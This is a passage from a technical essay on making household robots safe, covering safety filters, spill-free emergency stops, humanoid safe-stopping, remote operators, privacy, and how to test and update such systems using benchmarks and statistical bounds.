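The procedure can't settle this case if she has dementia. Her ability to make decisions may vary with the decision and from day to day, and a robot can't reliably assess it. The robot should never use force to wash her. If she refuses something urgent, such as insulin, it should alert a person who can judge the situation.

In the third case, a man tells the robot to stand in the doorway so that his wife can't leave. He is the registered owner and the robot has identified him correctly, so a check based on ownership would approve the order. The check for harm should catch it, because the robot would be confining another adult. The robot refuses and moves out of the way.

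A request to report when she goes out is much harder for the robot to judge, because it could be innocent. Manufacturers can avoid the need to guess by leaving out some functions entirely, such as secretly following or recording another adult. They can also give each adult an account that the other can't delete, and show both of them every change to the rules. These protections shouldn't depend on a model's judgement, particularly since the models that Han and colleagues tested tended to give privacy too little weight.

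Choosing whom to alert is also difficult. A message to the registered owner would go to the abuser, while an automatic call to the police could be mistaken or make the danger worse. A safer default is to give the wife a private way to ask for help when she chooses.

In *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of attitudes to social robots at home, a few participants wanted to be able to cover or unplug the sensors. Anyone in the home should be able to do this, but a robot with covered cameras can't see a child on the floor. It should therefore treat a covered camera as a request to stop.

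### Risky requests from competent adults

The procedure leaves open what the robot should do when an adult asks for something that could harm only herself. For example, the grandmother may know about her tablets, understand the risk and want a small sherry anyway. LUDIUS counts it as a failure if the robot serves alcohol to someone whose medication restricts it.

The argument for bringing the sherry is that she has the right to make this choice. She could pour it herself if she could reach the bottle, so a refusal would take the decision away from her only because she is frail. Refusing might also be more dangerous than the drink, if she climbed on a chair to get the bottle. And if the robot uses her medical information to overrule her, she has a good reason to stop sharing it.

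The argument for refusing is that the robot can't be sure she understands. She may be confused that evening, or someone may be pressuring her. Unlike a cupboard, the robot would also take part in whatever happened next. Small error rates also add up across a large fleet. If 10,000 robots each received one such request a week and misjudged the person's competence 1% of the time, they would make 100 mistakes a week.

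Whether the robot should refuse her instructions depends largely on how serious the harm could be and how reliably anyone can tell that she is competent. Refusal is easier to defend when death or permanent injury is likely, because the harm can't be undone. For smaller risks, always refusing would restrict every competent adult to protect the few whom the robot would misjudge. She and her doctor could settle many of these questions in advance, while she is clearly competent.

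The robot should follow a resident's instructions when the risk is modest and falls only on her. If a resident who takes tablets asked for sherry, the robot would remind her once about the tablets and bring the sherry if she still wanted it.

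## What the robot should do when a check fails

If a check fails while the robot is standing still with empty hands, it only has to refuse the request. If it is already carrying hot tea across the living room, it also needs a fallback that brings it and the mug to rest without hurting anyone. A badly designed fallback can do more harm than the fault that triggered it.

### Seven responses

The table lists the main responses, starting with those that disturb the errand least.

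| Response | On the tea errand | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the motion | Pass the child on the far side of the room | The new path may cross a loose rug |
| Slow down | Drop from 1.4 to 0.5 m/s | A running child still closes the gap |
| Stop | Stand still with the mug level | Hard braking throws the tea forward |
| Put the load down | Set the mug on a high shelf | There may be no clear surface within reach |
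| Move away | Back off from the child | Someone may be standing behind the robot |
| Ask | Call the parent to take the mug | Nobody may hear |
| Call a remote operator | Let a trained person look through the cameras | It is slow and shows a stranger the room |

The robot doesn't have to work through the list in order. It can begin any of the first five responses within a fraction of a second, but a question takes several seconds to answer and a remote operator may take minutes. It should therefore make the situation safe before it asks anyone for help.

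Stopping can leave people in danger at home, although it is usually the safest choice for an arm bolted to a factory bench. If a home robot freezes while its arm is pressing a child's hand against a table, the hand stays trapped. If it halts while moving the lamp from the earlier example, the cord may keep pulling on the pitcher. It may also leave a pan on the heat. Tsai and colleagues count an unfinished delivery as safe non-completion if it ends in a stable state without harm, which a robot that has stopped with hot tea above a child's head has not yet reached.

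### How a safety filter works

A safety filter can handle the two mildest responses, adjusting the motion and slowing down. Many recent filters use a control barrier function, which is a number $h$ that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If an arm must stay 0.2 metres from a person, $h$ is the distance between them minus 0.2. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

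$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

With $\alpha$ set to 2 per second and the person standing still, the condition gives these speed limits:

| Distance to the person | Margin $h$ | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
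| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |

If the VLA keeps commanding the arm to move towards the person at 0.5 metres a second, the filter passes the command unchanged until the arm is 0.45 metres away. From then on the margin shrinks exponentially, to about 3 centimetres after one second and half a centimetre after two, but it never reaches zero.

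Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

A sideways movement that keeps the distance the same passes untouched, so the arm can still slide around the person.

The condition also applies when the person moves. If a child walks towards the arm at 1 metre a second when the margin is 0.3 metres, the margin is allowed to shrink at no more than 0.6 metres a second, so the arm has to retreat at 0.4 metres a second. If a wall blocks the retreat, no command satisfies the condition. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the robot has located the person correctly and can brake as hard as the filter requires. With $\alpha$ at 2, the arm in the example starts braking at 1 metre per second squared. With $\alpha$ at 10, it starts only when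 the margin is down to 5 centimetres and has to brake five times as hard.

### Backup trajectories and trusted controllers

A barrier function works best when the robot can respond almost at once. When a response takes longer, such as stopping a walking robot, a filter can keep a backup trajectory ready. Before allowing a movement, the filter checks that the robot could still reach a safe state afterwards. If the check fails, the robot follows the last backup that passed.

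Suppose a robot is carrying tea at 1.4 metres a second towards a child 3 metres ahead. It needs 1.1 metres to stop without spilling, and must end up at least 1 metre from her. The next half-second action chunk would bring the robot to 2.3 metres from her. It could still stop 1.2 metres away, so the filter approves the chunk. If the robot also carried out the following chunk, it would end up only 0.5 metres from her after stopping, so the filter rejects that chunk and begins stopping the robot.

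This assumes the child stays where she is. If she might walk towards the robot at 1 metre a second during the 1.6 seconds it takes to stop, the robot would have to start braking 3.7 metres away. Few living rooms have that much space, so the robot would have to walk more slowly from the start.

Another design gives full control to a simple controller whenever the policy's next command could lead to a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. Engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the switch in advance, which is much easier than verifying a VLA.

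However, switching can be abrupt. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares a switching filter with a smoother filter that uses a learned barrier function, on a robot arm handling a bag that could spill. From two of the starting positions, the smoother filter reduced failures and raised task success, while the other filters reduced failures but made the robot stall more often.

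Both designs depend on a correct estimate of what the robot can still do. Tsai and colleagues ask whether a robot would notice that a new load or a crowded room had made this estimate wrong. The 1.1 metres in the example would be too short if the mug were fuller.

### Filters under VLAs

*VLSA* (2025) introduced AEGIS, a filter applied to a VLA's output. A vision-language component identifies the most critical obstacle, and a barrier function corrects any command that would bring the gripper too close to it. But a robot that keeps its gripper clear of a glass can still knock the glass over with its forearm. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked the obstacle as it moved. The barrier calculation took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases on a laptop processor.

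In simulation with moving obstacles, this filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task success fell from 62.9% to 61.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A collision meant that the obstacle moved more than a millimetre out of place.

Most of what changed doesn't show up in the success rate. This table breaks down the runs with stationary obstacles, which used a version of the filter without tracking.

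| Outcome | VLA alone | VLA with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished, obstacle undisturbed | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Task finished, obstacle disturbed | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Task unfinished, obstacle undisturbed | 1.5% | 21.9% |
| Task unfinished, obstacle disturbed | 38.5% | 16.5% |

The filter more than tripled the share of runs that succeeded without disturbing the obstacle. It also raised the share that failed without disturbing it from 1.5% to 21.9%, a tradeoff that is worthwhile if the obstacle is a child. On a real arm, the filter reduced the number of runs with obstacle contact from 11 of 16 to 3, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

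Safety interventions affect task performance very differently from task to task, as results in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) show. On one task, the VLA alone never avoided the obstacle and succeeded in 6% of runs. With AEGIS it succeeded in 92%, presumably because collisions had been causing the failures. On another task, the paper's own method raised collision avoidance from 52% to 92%, but success fell from 72% to 68% and the average run grew from 173 steps to 484.

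Perception seems to limit these filters more than the mathematics does. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that filters given the exact positions of obstacles preserved task success better than filters working from camera images. The camera-based filters also still had high collision rates on two tasks. In one of Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model named the wrong object in six of 624 runs, so the filter protected something else. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's attention to guide the filter. This avoids running a second large model, but the filter may overlook whatever the VLA overlooks.

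None of this yet shows that such a filter would protect a toddler. Agarwal's obstacles were objects moving at 5 centimetres a second, and a toddler can easily walk 20 times as fast. Agarwal's filter also lets the VLA's original command through when no command satisfies the condition. That is tolerable in an experiment, but a home robot needs a fallback for this case.

### Stopping with a hot drink

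The filters above treat the robot's hand as empty. The water experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026). A robot arm was carrying a cylinder 8 centimetres wide, filled with water to a depth of 10 centimetres, at about half a metre a second when the emergency stop began.

The stop that modelled the liquid cut the tilt from 22.3 degrees with a plain stop to 5.3, close to the chosen limit of 5, but took 0.87 seconds instead of 0.73. A revised version of the paper gives these times as 0.98 and 0.72 seconds, so the gentler stop may take about a quarter of a second longer. From a second stopping point, it took no longer than the plain stop.

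The controller treats the liquid as a pendulum hanging inside the container, with the surface always at right angles to the rod. It repeatedly calculates the fastest stop that keeps the angle between the rod and the container within the limit. It can also tip the container into the braking, as a waiter tips a tray.

The method depends on predicting how the liquid will swing. When the researchers set the model's pendulum 50% too long, the surface tilted by 8.1 degrees. With the pendulum 50% too short, the tilt was only 1.8 degrees and the stop took 0.99 seconds, so a robot should assume a shorter pendulum when the length is uncertain. Hynninen and Kyrki warn that the shape of a real mug can make the model hard to tune or even unusable. Their method also assumes that the arm is free to move in any direction as it stops, which it isn't when a child is beside it.

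A simple calculation shows what this means for a walking robot. Steady braking at a rate $a$ tilts the surface of a liquid in an upright mug by an angle $\beta$, where

$$\tan\beta = \frac{a}{g}.$$

A 5-degree limit allows braking at about 0.86 metres per second squared. From 1.4 metres per second, the robot would need 1.6 seconds and 1.1 metres to stop. That is nearly twice the earlier estimate of 0.6 metres, which applied the arm's stopping time to a walking robot. From 0.5 metres per second, it would need 0.6 seconds and 15 centimetres. Braking suddenly makes the liquid swing further, so these distances are minimums unless the robot also tips the mug.

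The robot should therefore carry hot tea at about 0.5 metres a second whenever a child is in the room. Crossing five metres would take 10 seconds instead of under 4, but few people would mind the wait. The filter also needs a low $\alpha$. At this speed, an $\alpha$ of 10 would require braking that tilts the tea by 27 degrees, compared with about 6 degrees for an $\alpha$ of 2 and 3 degrees for an $\alpha$ of 1.

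Pouring less tea also helps, and a lid would help more. In the plain stop, the water rose 16 millimetres up the side of the container, so by that measure a mug of the same width with 20 millimetres of free space above the tea wouldn't have spilled.

If the child stands up two metres ahead, a robot moving at 0.5 metres a second has time to stop gently. It can then put the mug on a surface she can't reach, back away and tell the parent where the tea is. The delivery has failed, but the restriction on the mug still applies until the tea cools or an adult takes it. If no surface is suitable, the robot should hold the mug still on the side away from her and call the parent.

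The hardest case is when a child appears too close for the robot to stop gently. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot put avoiding the person ahead of limiting the spill. That is clearly right if the mug holds cold water, but if it holds scalding tea, a hard stop throws the tea towards the child, and the burn could be worse than a slow bump from a padded arm. A bump could also spill the tea or knock her over, so neither choice is good. Turning the mug away from her while braking may be better, but nobody appears to have tested this.

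### Humanoids that can't simply switch off

A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power in an emergency makes it fall and hit things around it, as *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The robot instead needs a controller that brings it to a stable pose, but that controller won't succeed from every position. A robot in mid-stride or leaning over a table may fall or hit something before it reaches that pose.

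Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from a robot's current state, whether it could stop safely. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. In simulation, they triggered a stop at many points in those recordings and trained the network on whether the robot reached its final pose without falling or colliding. Picking up and putting down were the riskiest phases, because the arms could hit something as they moved to that pose. A home robot holding tea would need a final pose that keeps the mug level.

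On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the moments when a stop would have failed, but only 70.0% of those when it would have worked. If every warning triggered a stop, the robot would rarely finish a chore. In simulation, the share of unsafe moments the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7% on high-friction surfaces, which made the robot trip over its own feet as it braked. A robot that walks from a tiled kitchen onto a carpet could have the same problem.

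Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold, which recognised over 99% of unsafe moments, would satisfy SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability. That seems premature, since the figure comes from a simulation of one task and the threshold also rejected 38% of safe moments.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Stop, a system that lets a robot choose between stopping and falling. One network estimates the probability of a successful stop, and another estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable fall. The robot tries to stop only if both networks have given five favourable readings in a row. Otherwise it goes into damping mode, in which the joints resist movement as it sinks to the ground. The networks update 50 times a second and the check uses readings the robot already has, so the decision is immediate.

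The stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It did best at speeds below 2 metres a second, and a home robot should walk more slowly than that indoors.

Choosing to fall is harder to justify in a home. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 ended in a fall. Safe-Stop wrongly approved only 31 of those, or 3.9%, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked. The robot would therefore have fallen 2,288 times instead of 797, nearly always in damping mode. Because two out of three rejected stops would have succeeded, choosing the damped fall makes sense only if it does less than about a third of the harm of an ordinary one. Nobody knows whether that is true when a child is next to the robot, and neither network takes account of who is standing nearby.

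Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials on a real G1. On the hardest of five movements, 28 of 30 stops failed, as the system had predicted. On each of the three easiest, one to three of 30 failed. But the team hadn't recorded the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the networks' own outputs, so the trials are weak evidence that the networks' predictions were right.

A robot can also lower itself before anything goes wrong. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a workplace humanoid from Agility Robotics that responds to people it detects by steering around them, stopping or sitting down. A seated robot has much less distance to fall. Sitting down would also suit a home robot with empty hands, but one holding a mug of tea should put it down first, because sitting would lower the tea to the height of a toddler's face.

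### Handing over to a remote operator

Some problems remain after the robot has stopped. The hallway may be blocked, or the robot may not be able to tell whether the liquid on the floor is water or bleach. If nobody at home can help, a remote operator can look through the cameras and decide what to do.

A remote operator reacts too slowly to prevent a collision. Suppose video takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the operator reacts in 0.3 seconds and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return. A robot walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover 70 centimetres in those 0.5 seconds, even if the operator was watching the right part of the screen. At 0.3 metres a second it would cover 15 centimetres, so the robot should move slowly under remote control. Agarwal runs both the policy and the filter on local hardware so that protection doesn't depend on the network. The same filter should check the operator's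 commands, because people make mistakes too.

The robot also has to call human operators sparingly. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that defers too readily can overwhelm its operators and add delay. If a failure detector raised 12 alarms a day in each of 10,000 homes, and every alarm led to a call, operators would receive 120,000 calls a day. At three minutes per call, answering them would take 750 people working eight-hour shifts. If the robots handled minor problems such as dropped socks themselves and called about only one alarm in 20, about 38 people would be enough, though calls would bunch together at busy times of day.

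An operator can't tell from the camera picture alone that the tea is hot, that a visitor is allergic to peanuts or that the owner has put the study off limits. The robot should therefore send its standing restrictions and the reason for the alarm along with the picture.

Sometimes nobody will answer, so the robot should call only from a position it can hold without help, such as standing out of the way with the mug on a high shelf. If nobody answers within a couple of minutes, it can message the household and stay where it is. A humanoid uses power just to stand, so it should sit down or return to its charger before the battery runs low. If the connection drops while an operator is steering, the robot should stop safely once it has gone a set time without a new command. If that limit is 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 0.3 metres a second would travel 6 centimetres before it began to brake.

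### Remote control of NEO

1X is building remote control into its product from the start. NEO's owners can use a service called Expert Mode to schedule remote experts for harder chores, and the experts will take over through the robot's cameras, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*.

Experts are scheduled to help NEO with chores, not to respond to emergencies. An expert booked for Tuesday afternoon can't help if a check fails on Monday night while NEO is handling a mug of tea. Unless operators are also on call, NEO's fallbacks have to work without them.

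Mielnik worries that this arrangement will attract attackers who want to take over a robot that can move around a home and use its hands, and that even well-meaning operators may see things the household would rather keep private. Mielnik thinks 1X has shown little interest in solving the privacy problem. Any device with a camera raises similar concerns, but a robot, unlike a fixed camera, can follow someone into a bedroom.

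### Cameras, stored video and guests

In 2020, a test Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet, and screenshots ended up on Facebook. Sinha and colleagues cite the incident from Eileen Guo's investigation in *MIT Technology Review*. The pictures leaked through contract workers hired to label images for training. Encryption wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the workers were supposed to see the pictures.

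A humanoid with remote operators has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its cameras are at head height, it works in every room, and the company has a strong reason to keep the video because recordings of failed chores are valuable training data. Permission to view a scene to fix a problem shouldn't include permission to store the video or train on it.

Safety monitoring needs some records, such as the logs that might have shown what caused the accident in Xiangyang. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to overwrite its video every minute or so and save a clip only after an unexpected contact, a fall or an emergency stop. Saving a minute for each of 12 daily failure alarms would add up to 73 hours of home video a year. The robot can keep records of joint positions, speeds and forces for longer, because they can explain many contact accidents and reveal much less about the people involved.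 The household should hold the saved clips and decide who sees them, but an injured guest also needs a way to obtain them.

Guests are the hardest group to protect because they haven't agreed to the company's terms, and the owner can't accept them for a visiting friend or a neighbour's child. The robot should show clearly when a remote person is watching, and anyone in the room should be able to end the session. Software can also replace people with plain outlines before the video leaves the house. Removing people from the video would be dangerous, since the operator has to know where a child is. Even an outline can be revealing in a bathroom, so remote viewing should be off there by default.

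Supporters of remote staff can fairly argue that a trained person will understand a strange situation better than today's models, and that a robot with nobody to call might guess what to do. Each problem the staff solve may also help the robot handle similar ones alone. But remote access lets a stranger see inside the home and control the robot's strong hands, and it gives attackers another way in.

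Most of the safety benefit comes from short operator sessions that the robot requests after it has stopped, with people shown only as outlines. Letting operators look in at any time and letting the company keep video mainly help the robot finish more chores and the company improve its product. A household can reasonably accept the short sessions but refuse unrestricted access and video storage, and the manufacturer should let it do so without disabling any safety function.

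A grandmother who lives alone may want an operator to be able to see her if she falls and doesn't answer the robot, because the operator could call an ambulance within a minute. She can agree to this in advance, for that situation only, and choose whether a relative gets the first call.

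## Testing the monitoring system before sale and after updates

Checks and fallbacks that each work alone can still fail when combined, so a manufacturer has to test the whole system before selling it. Sinha and colleagues point out that testing safety in the real world is unsafe, slow and costly. A sensible programme therefore starts where mistakes do little harm and moves towards real homes as the results improve.

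| Stage | What testers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Drive the arm into a force gauge and a child dummy, cover a camera, cut the network | Peak force, reaction time, response to a broken part | Whether the robot recognises danger in a real room |
| Simulation | Run thousands of errands with deliberately varied hazards | Which combinations defeat the checks | Exact contact forces, or how a real child behaves |
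| Mock home | Repeat the worst cases with water, dummies and padded obstacles | Whether real sensors, floors and motors change the result | How often such cases arise in daily life |
| Supervised home trials | Let the robot do ordinary chores while a trained person holds a stop button | False alarms, odd requests, everyday clutter | Rare harm, or what would happen without the supervisor |

Component tests can miss a fault that several parts share. If the planner, monitor and filter all use the same wrong estimate of where a child is, each may pass its own test and the robot may still walk into the child. Tsai and colleagues suggest corrupting a shared estimate on purpose and checking whether the robot still ends up in a safe state.

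In physical tests, they want an independent person ready to stop the robot. If that person steps in, the run counts as a rescue and is not credited to the monitor. They also warn against presenting a measured force or spill as direct evidence of injury.

### Paired tests and history tests

A robot that carries every mug slowly may never spill tea on a child, even if it doesn't detect that the tea is hot. A paired test, like those with the lamp's cord and the hot glass, can show whether it does. The tester repeats the request, changing only the dangerous fact, such as whether the cup is empty or full, and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes.

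For the cup, Tsai and colleagues would first send a padded obstacle into the robot's path, varying the load, floor grip and distance, to find out when a safe stop is possible. They would then let the robot choose when to brake and compare its choice with those measurements. They would leave some combinations of these conditions out of development to test whether the robot can handle new ones.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests VLAs on paired tasks based on 51 risky scenarios. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. Both versions need the same skill, so testers can tell whether a robot avoided the dangerous task or was too clumsy to do it. The benchmark also records how far the robot gets. "Attempt" means that its hand comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, and "commit" means that the hand or the object reaches a position from which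 the harm is nearly irreversible. A robot that drops the power bank just above the cooktop has committed, even though it didn't finish the task.

Four vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained only on the harmless versions of tasks also completed more of the dangerous versions as they improved. The same problem occurred on a real robot arm. Adding examples of refusals to the training didn't reliably fix it, because the models learned surface patterns that failed when the harmless and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

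*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, keeping the safety rule fixed and changing a harmless fact: the target object's colour, the wording of the request, the position of the objects or the room in the background. Including the unchanged versions, its 200 household tasks produce 1,000 scenarios. A manufacturer needs both kinds of test because a monitor should react to changes that affect safety, such as a cup being full, and ignore those that don't, such as the cup's colour.

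A history test, like the one with the paint-stained cloth, changes only an earlier event. In a history test with tea, the robot could abandon a delivery, leave the mug on a shelf and later get a request to clear the shelf. The mug may look the same after two minutes as after two hours, but the tea is likely to be scalding only after two minutes.

Tsai and colleagues call a test stateless if it starts from a clean scene and stateful if it continues from what earlier tasks left behind. Simulation suits stateful tests because testers can replay the same history and change a single event.

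### Simulating damage

Unlike ASIMOV's questions or HomeSafe-Bench's video clips, newer simulated benchmarks let the robot act and then measure what it did. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every object a health score that starts at 100. At each step, the object loses

$$d = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - E, 0),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the load from contact forces, $E$ is the load the object tolerates and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage builds up. If a wine glass tolerates a load of 20 and loses half a point for each unit above that, a load of 30 costs it 5 points per step. Similar formulas cover heat and liquid, though only in one of the two simulators that the benchmark supports.

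Most of its 32 tasks include a tempting shortcut that causes damage. GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but without damage in only 4%. It lit a wood fire in 60% of runs and caused damage every time.

The damage scores are approximations, and someone has to set the values for each object by hand. They still seem to have some relevance to real robots. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations with the damaging episodes removed, and another on demonstrations collected without damage feedback. On a real arm, the first policy behaved unsafely in 15% of 20 trials and the second in 75%.

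*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety scores to existing benchmarks and measures how badly a robot breaks a limit. For example, if the limit on contact force is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and any contact of 400 or more scores 1. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. The policy with the highest success rate, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine for safety.

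These scenes contain no people, and 200 newtons is about three times the force limit for an adult's trapped face. The simulator also smooths out brief impacts, so it can't replace a force gauge. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit. That may mean the limit doesn't suit the task, so testers should check their rules as well as the robots.

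### Checking rules over time

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks rules that depend on the order of events. Software turns each rule into a small state machine. For example, when the robot touches raw meat, the state machine enters a "contaminated" state, and touching a clean bowl before washing counts as a violation. The state machine resets once the robot has recovered, so that it can count repeat violations.

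Such rules need careful wording. The rule "keep the grip stable until release" would fail a robot that is still holding the mug properly when the recording ends, so Huang and colleagues allow for that case.

Researchers tested seven policies on 90 tasks across two simulators. In the kitchen simulator, policies broke at least one rule in 12% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. Longer tasks offer more opportunities to break a rule, but the violation rate per opportunity also rose, from about 3% to 7.5%.

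The monitor seems to raise few false alarms. It flagged 0.73% of the rule checks on human demonstrations in the kitchen, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations it found in demonstrations from both simulators. The reviewer also agreed with all 19 "safe" verdicts in a sample, but the sample is so small that up to about 15% of such verdicts could still be wrong. The monitor reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator, so a version that relied on a home robot's sensors would probably do worse.

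### Finding the worst cases and testing them in public

With random variation, most of the simulation time goes to harmless cases. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping the runs that come closest to harm, changing them slightly and running them again. For the tea errand, the first run might have a child two metres away. Later runs might have her closer, the mug fuller and the floor more slippery, until the robot can no longer stop safely.

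They would test the cases found this way in a public safety arena, a controlled physical home where different makers' robots do realistic chores under dangerous conditions. An annual competition would show progress and give makers a reason to improve.

One risk is that makers would train specifically for the arena. Fan and colleagues used their benchmark's safety labels to train a VLA, which raised its share of safe runs from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% on new starting positions. But the test covered the same group of tasks and safety rules. To reduce this risk, an arena would need secret scenarios that change every year.

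### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it on the tea errand |
|---|---|
| Harm | Force on the dummy and water landing on it, grouped by severity |
| Near misses | The mug tilts past its limit above the dummy, but nothing spills |
| Miss rate | Share of staged dangers that raise no alarm |
| False alarm rate | Share of safe errands that raise an alarm |
| Needless refusals | Share of safe errands the robot declines or abandons |
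| Interventions | Every time a supervisor or remote operator takes over |
| Safe way out | Share of the errand during which the robot could still stop or put the mug down safely |

For the last measure, testers can pause a simulated errand once a second, trigger the fallback from each point and count how many attempts end safely. They also need to count late alarms separately, because a warning that comes after the tea has spilled is no better than a miss.

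Testers also have to record whether the robot did anything. Before extra training, the three VLAs that Peng and colleagues tested seemed safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but in at least half of those safe runs they never touched a relevant object. After training, a VLA called π0.5 acted in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and the share of those runs that went wrong fell from 54% to 21%. The share of all runs with a violation therefore fell only from 22% (41% × 54%) to 18% (84% × 21%), although the risk once the robot acted had more than halved.

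### How many hours are enough

Suppose harmful events occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the rate is below one harmful event per 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without a harmful event. If one occurs during the trial, the trial needs about 47,000 hours in total. The table is based on each robot working four hours a day.

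| Rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time with 100 test robots | Events a year at that rate in a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 8 days | 14,600 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 75 days | 1,460 |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 21 years | 15 |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 205 years | 1.5 |

One event per 10,000 hours would be a poor record for a product that works around children, but no trial before sale can demonstrate a much lower rate.

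Testing a monitor on staged dangers is much faster than waiting for real ones. If it catches all of 300 staged dangers, its miss rate is probably below 1%. If such a danger arises once every 100 hours, and every alarm leads to a safe outcome, harm should occur less than once in 10,000 hours. But the staged dangers have to resemble the real ones, and somebody has to measure how often the real ones arise, which can be done in supervised home trials.

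The same formula works for tasks. Even if none of Figure's 420 trials in rented homes had harmed anyone, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 0.7% per task. At that rate, a robot doing 40 tasks a day could still harm someone twice a week.

In an example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot that is 99% reliable makes 100 mistakes a day. Cutting that to one would require 99.99% reliability. Most of the 100 mistakes may be harmless, so Sinha and colleagues want safety results broken down by severity.

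All these calculations assume that the test resembles later use. Thirty thousand hours without a harmful event in tidy flats without children provide little evidence that the robot is safe around a toddler. A supervisor who stops the robot early may also prevent harm that the trial was meant to count, so testers should count each intervention as a harmful event unless a replay shows that no harm would have followed.

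### After a model update

Test results apply only to the software version that was tested. Retraining can change a huge number of parameters at once, so engineers can't tell from the changes alone which behaviours are affected.

Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5 that differed only in their training. Success rose from 17.8% for the weakest to 54.7% for the strongest, while the overall violation rate stayed at about 5 per 100 opportunities. Between those two versions, however, unstable grasps fell from 4.4 to 2.5 per 100 opportunities, and failures to get contents into the intended container rose from 3.8 to 8.2. A maker that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase, which is important for tasks such as pouring tea.

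The simplest response to each update is for the maker to rerun its whole simulation suite and repeat the most important physical tests. This catches the return of known dangers, but it can't reveal a new kind of mistake that no test covers.

Shadow running tests a new model in real homes without adding physical risk. The new model receives live camera images and proposes movements, while the old model controls the robot. Engineers then study the cases in which the two models disagree or a proposal would have set off an alarm. The method can't show what the proposed movements would have led to, because the new model never controls the robot. It also gives a model under test more data about the household, so it should run on the robot itself or with the family's consent.

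In a staged release, a few households get the update first. If 100 of 10,000 robots receive it, they need 75 days to collect 30,000 hours. A company that updates its model every month would collect only 12,000 hours per version, enough to rule out a rate of one harmful event per 4,000 hours. Starting in homes without small children would lower the risk, but it would leave out evidence from homes with small children, which matters most.

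The last option is a monitor that doesn't change when the model does. If a separate safety function caps the arm's speed and force, contact tests at those caps remain valid whatever the new model outputs, as long as the hardware stays the same.

A fixed monitor that recognises mistakes is less dependable, because the share it catches depends on which mistakes the robot makes. Suppose it catches 95% of bad grasps and 60% of spills. If four in five mistakes are bad grasps and the rest are spills, it catches 88% overall. If an update raises the share of spills to three in five, the same monitor catches only 74%.

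Makers should combine all four options and release fewer, larger updates, so that they can collect more evidence on each version. An urgent safety fix can't wait 75 days, but it should be as small as possible and easy to reverse.

### Incident records

To learn from an accident, a maker has to know which software was running and what each part of it did. The record should include:

- the versions of the model, monitors and filters
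- the instruction and who gave it
- the sensor readings, alarms and contact forces
- the command the model proposed and the one that reached the motors
- whether a person was steering the robot
- what happened to anyone nearby, including near misses

Comparing the model's command with the final command shows whether the model proposed a dangerous action, the filter failed to block it, or the filter itself caused the problem. The maker should also log hours of use for each software version, because injury rates can't be calculated without them.

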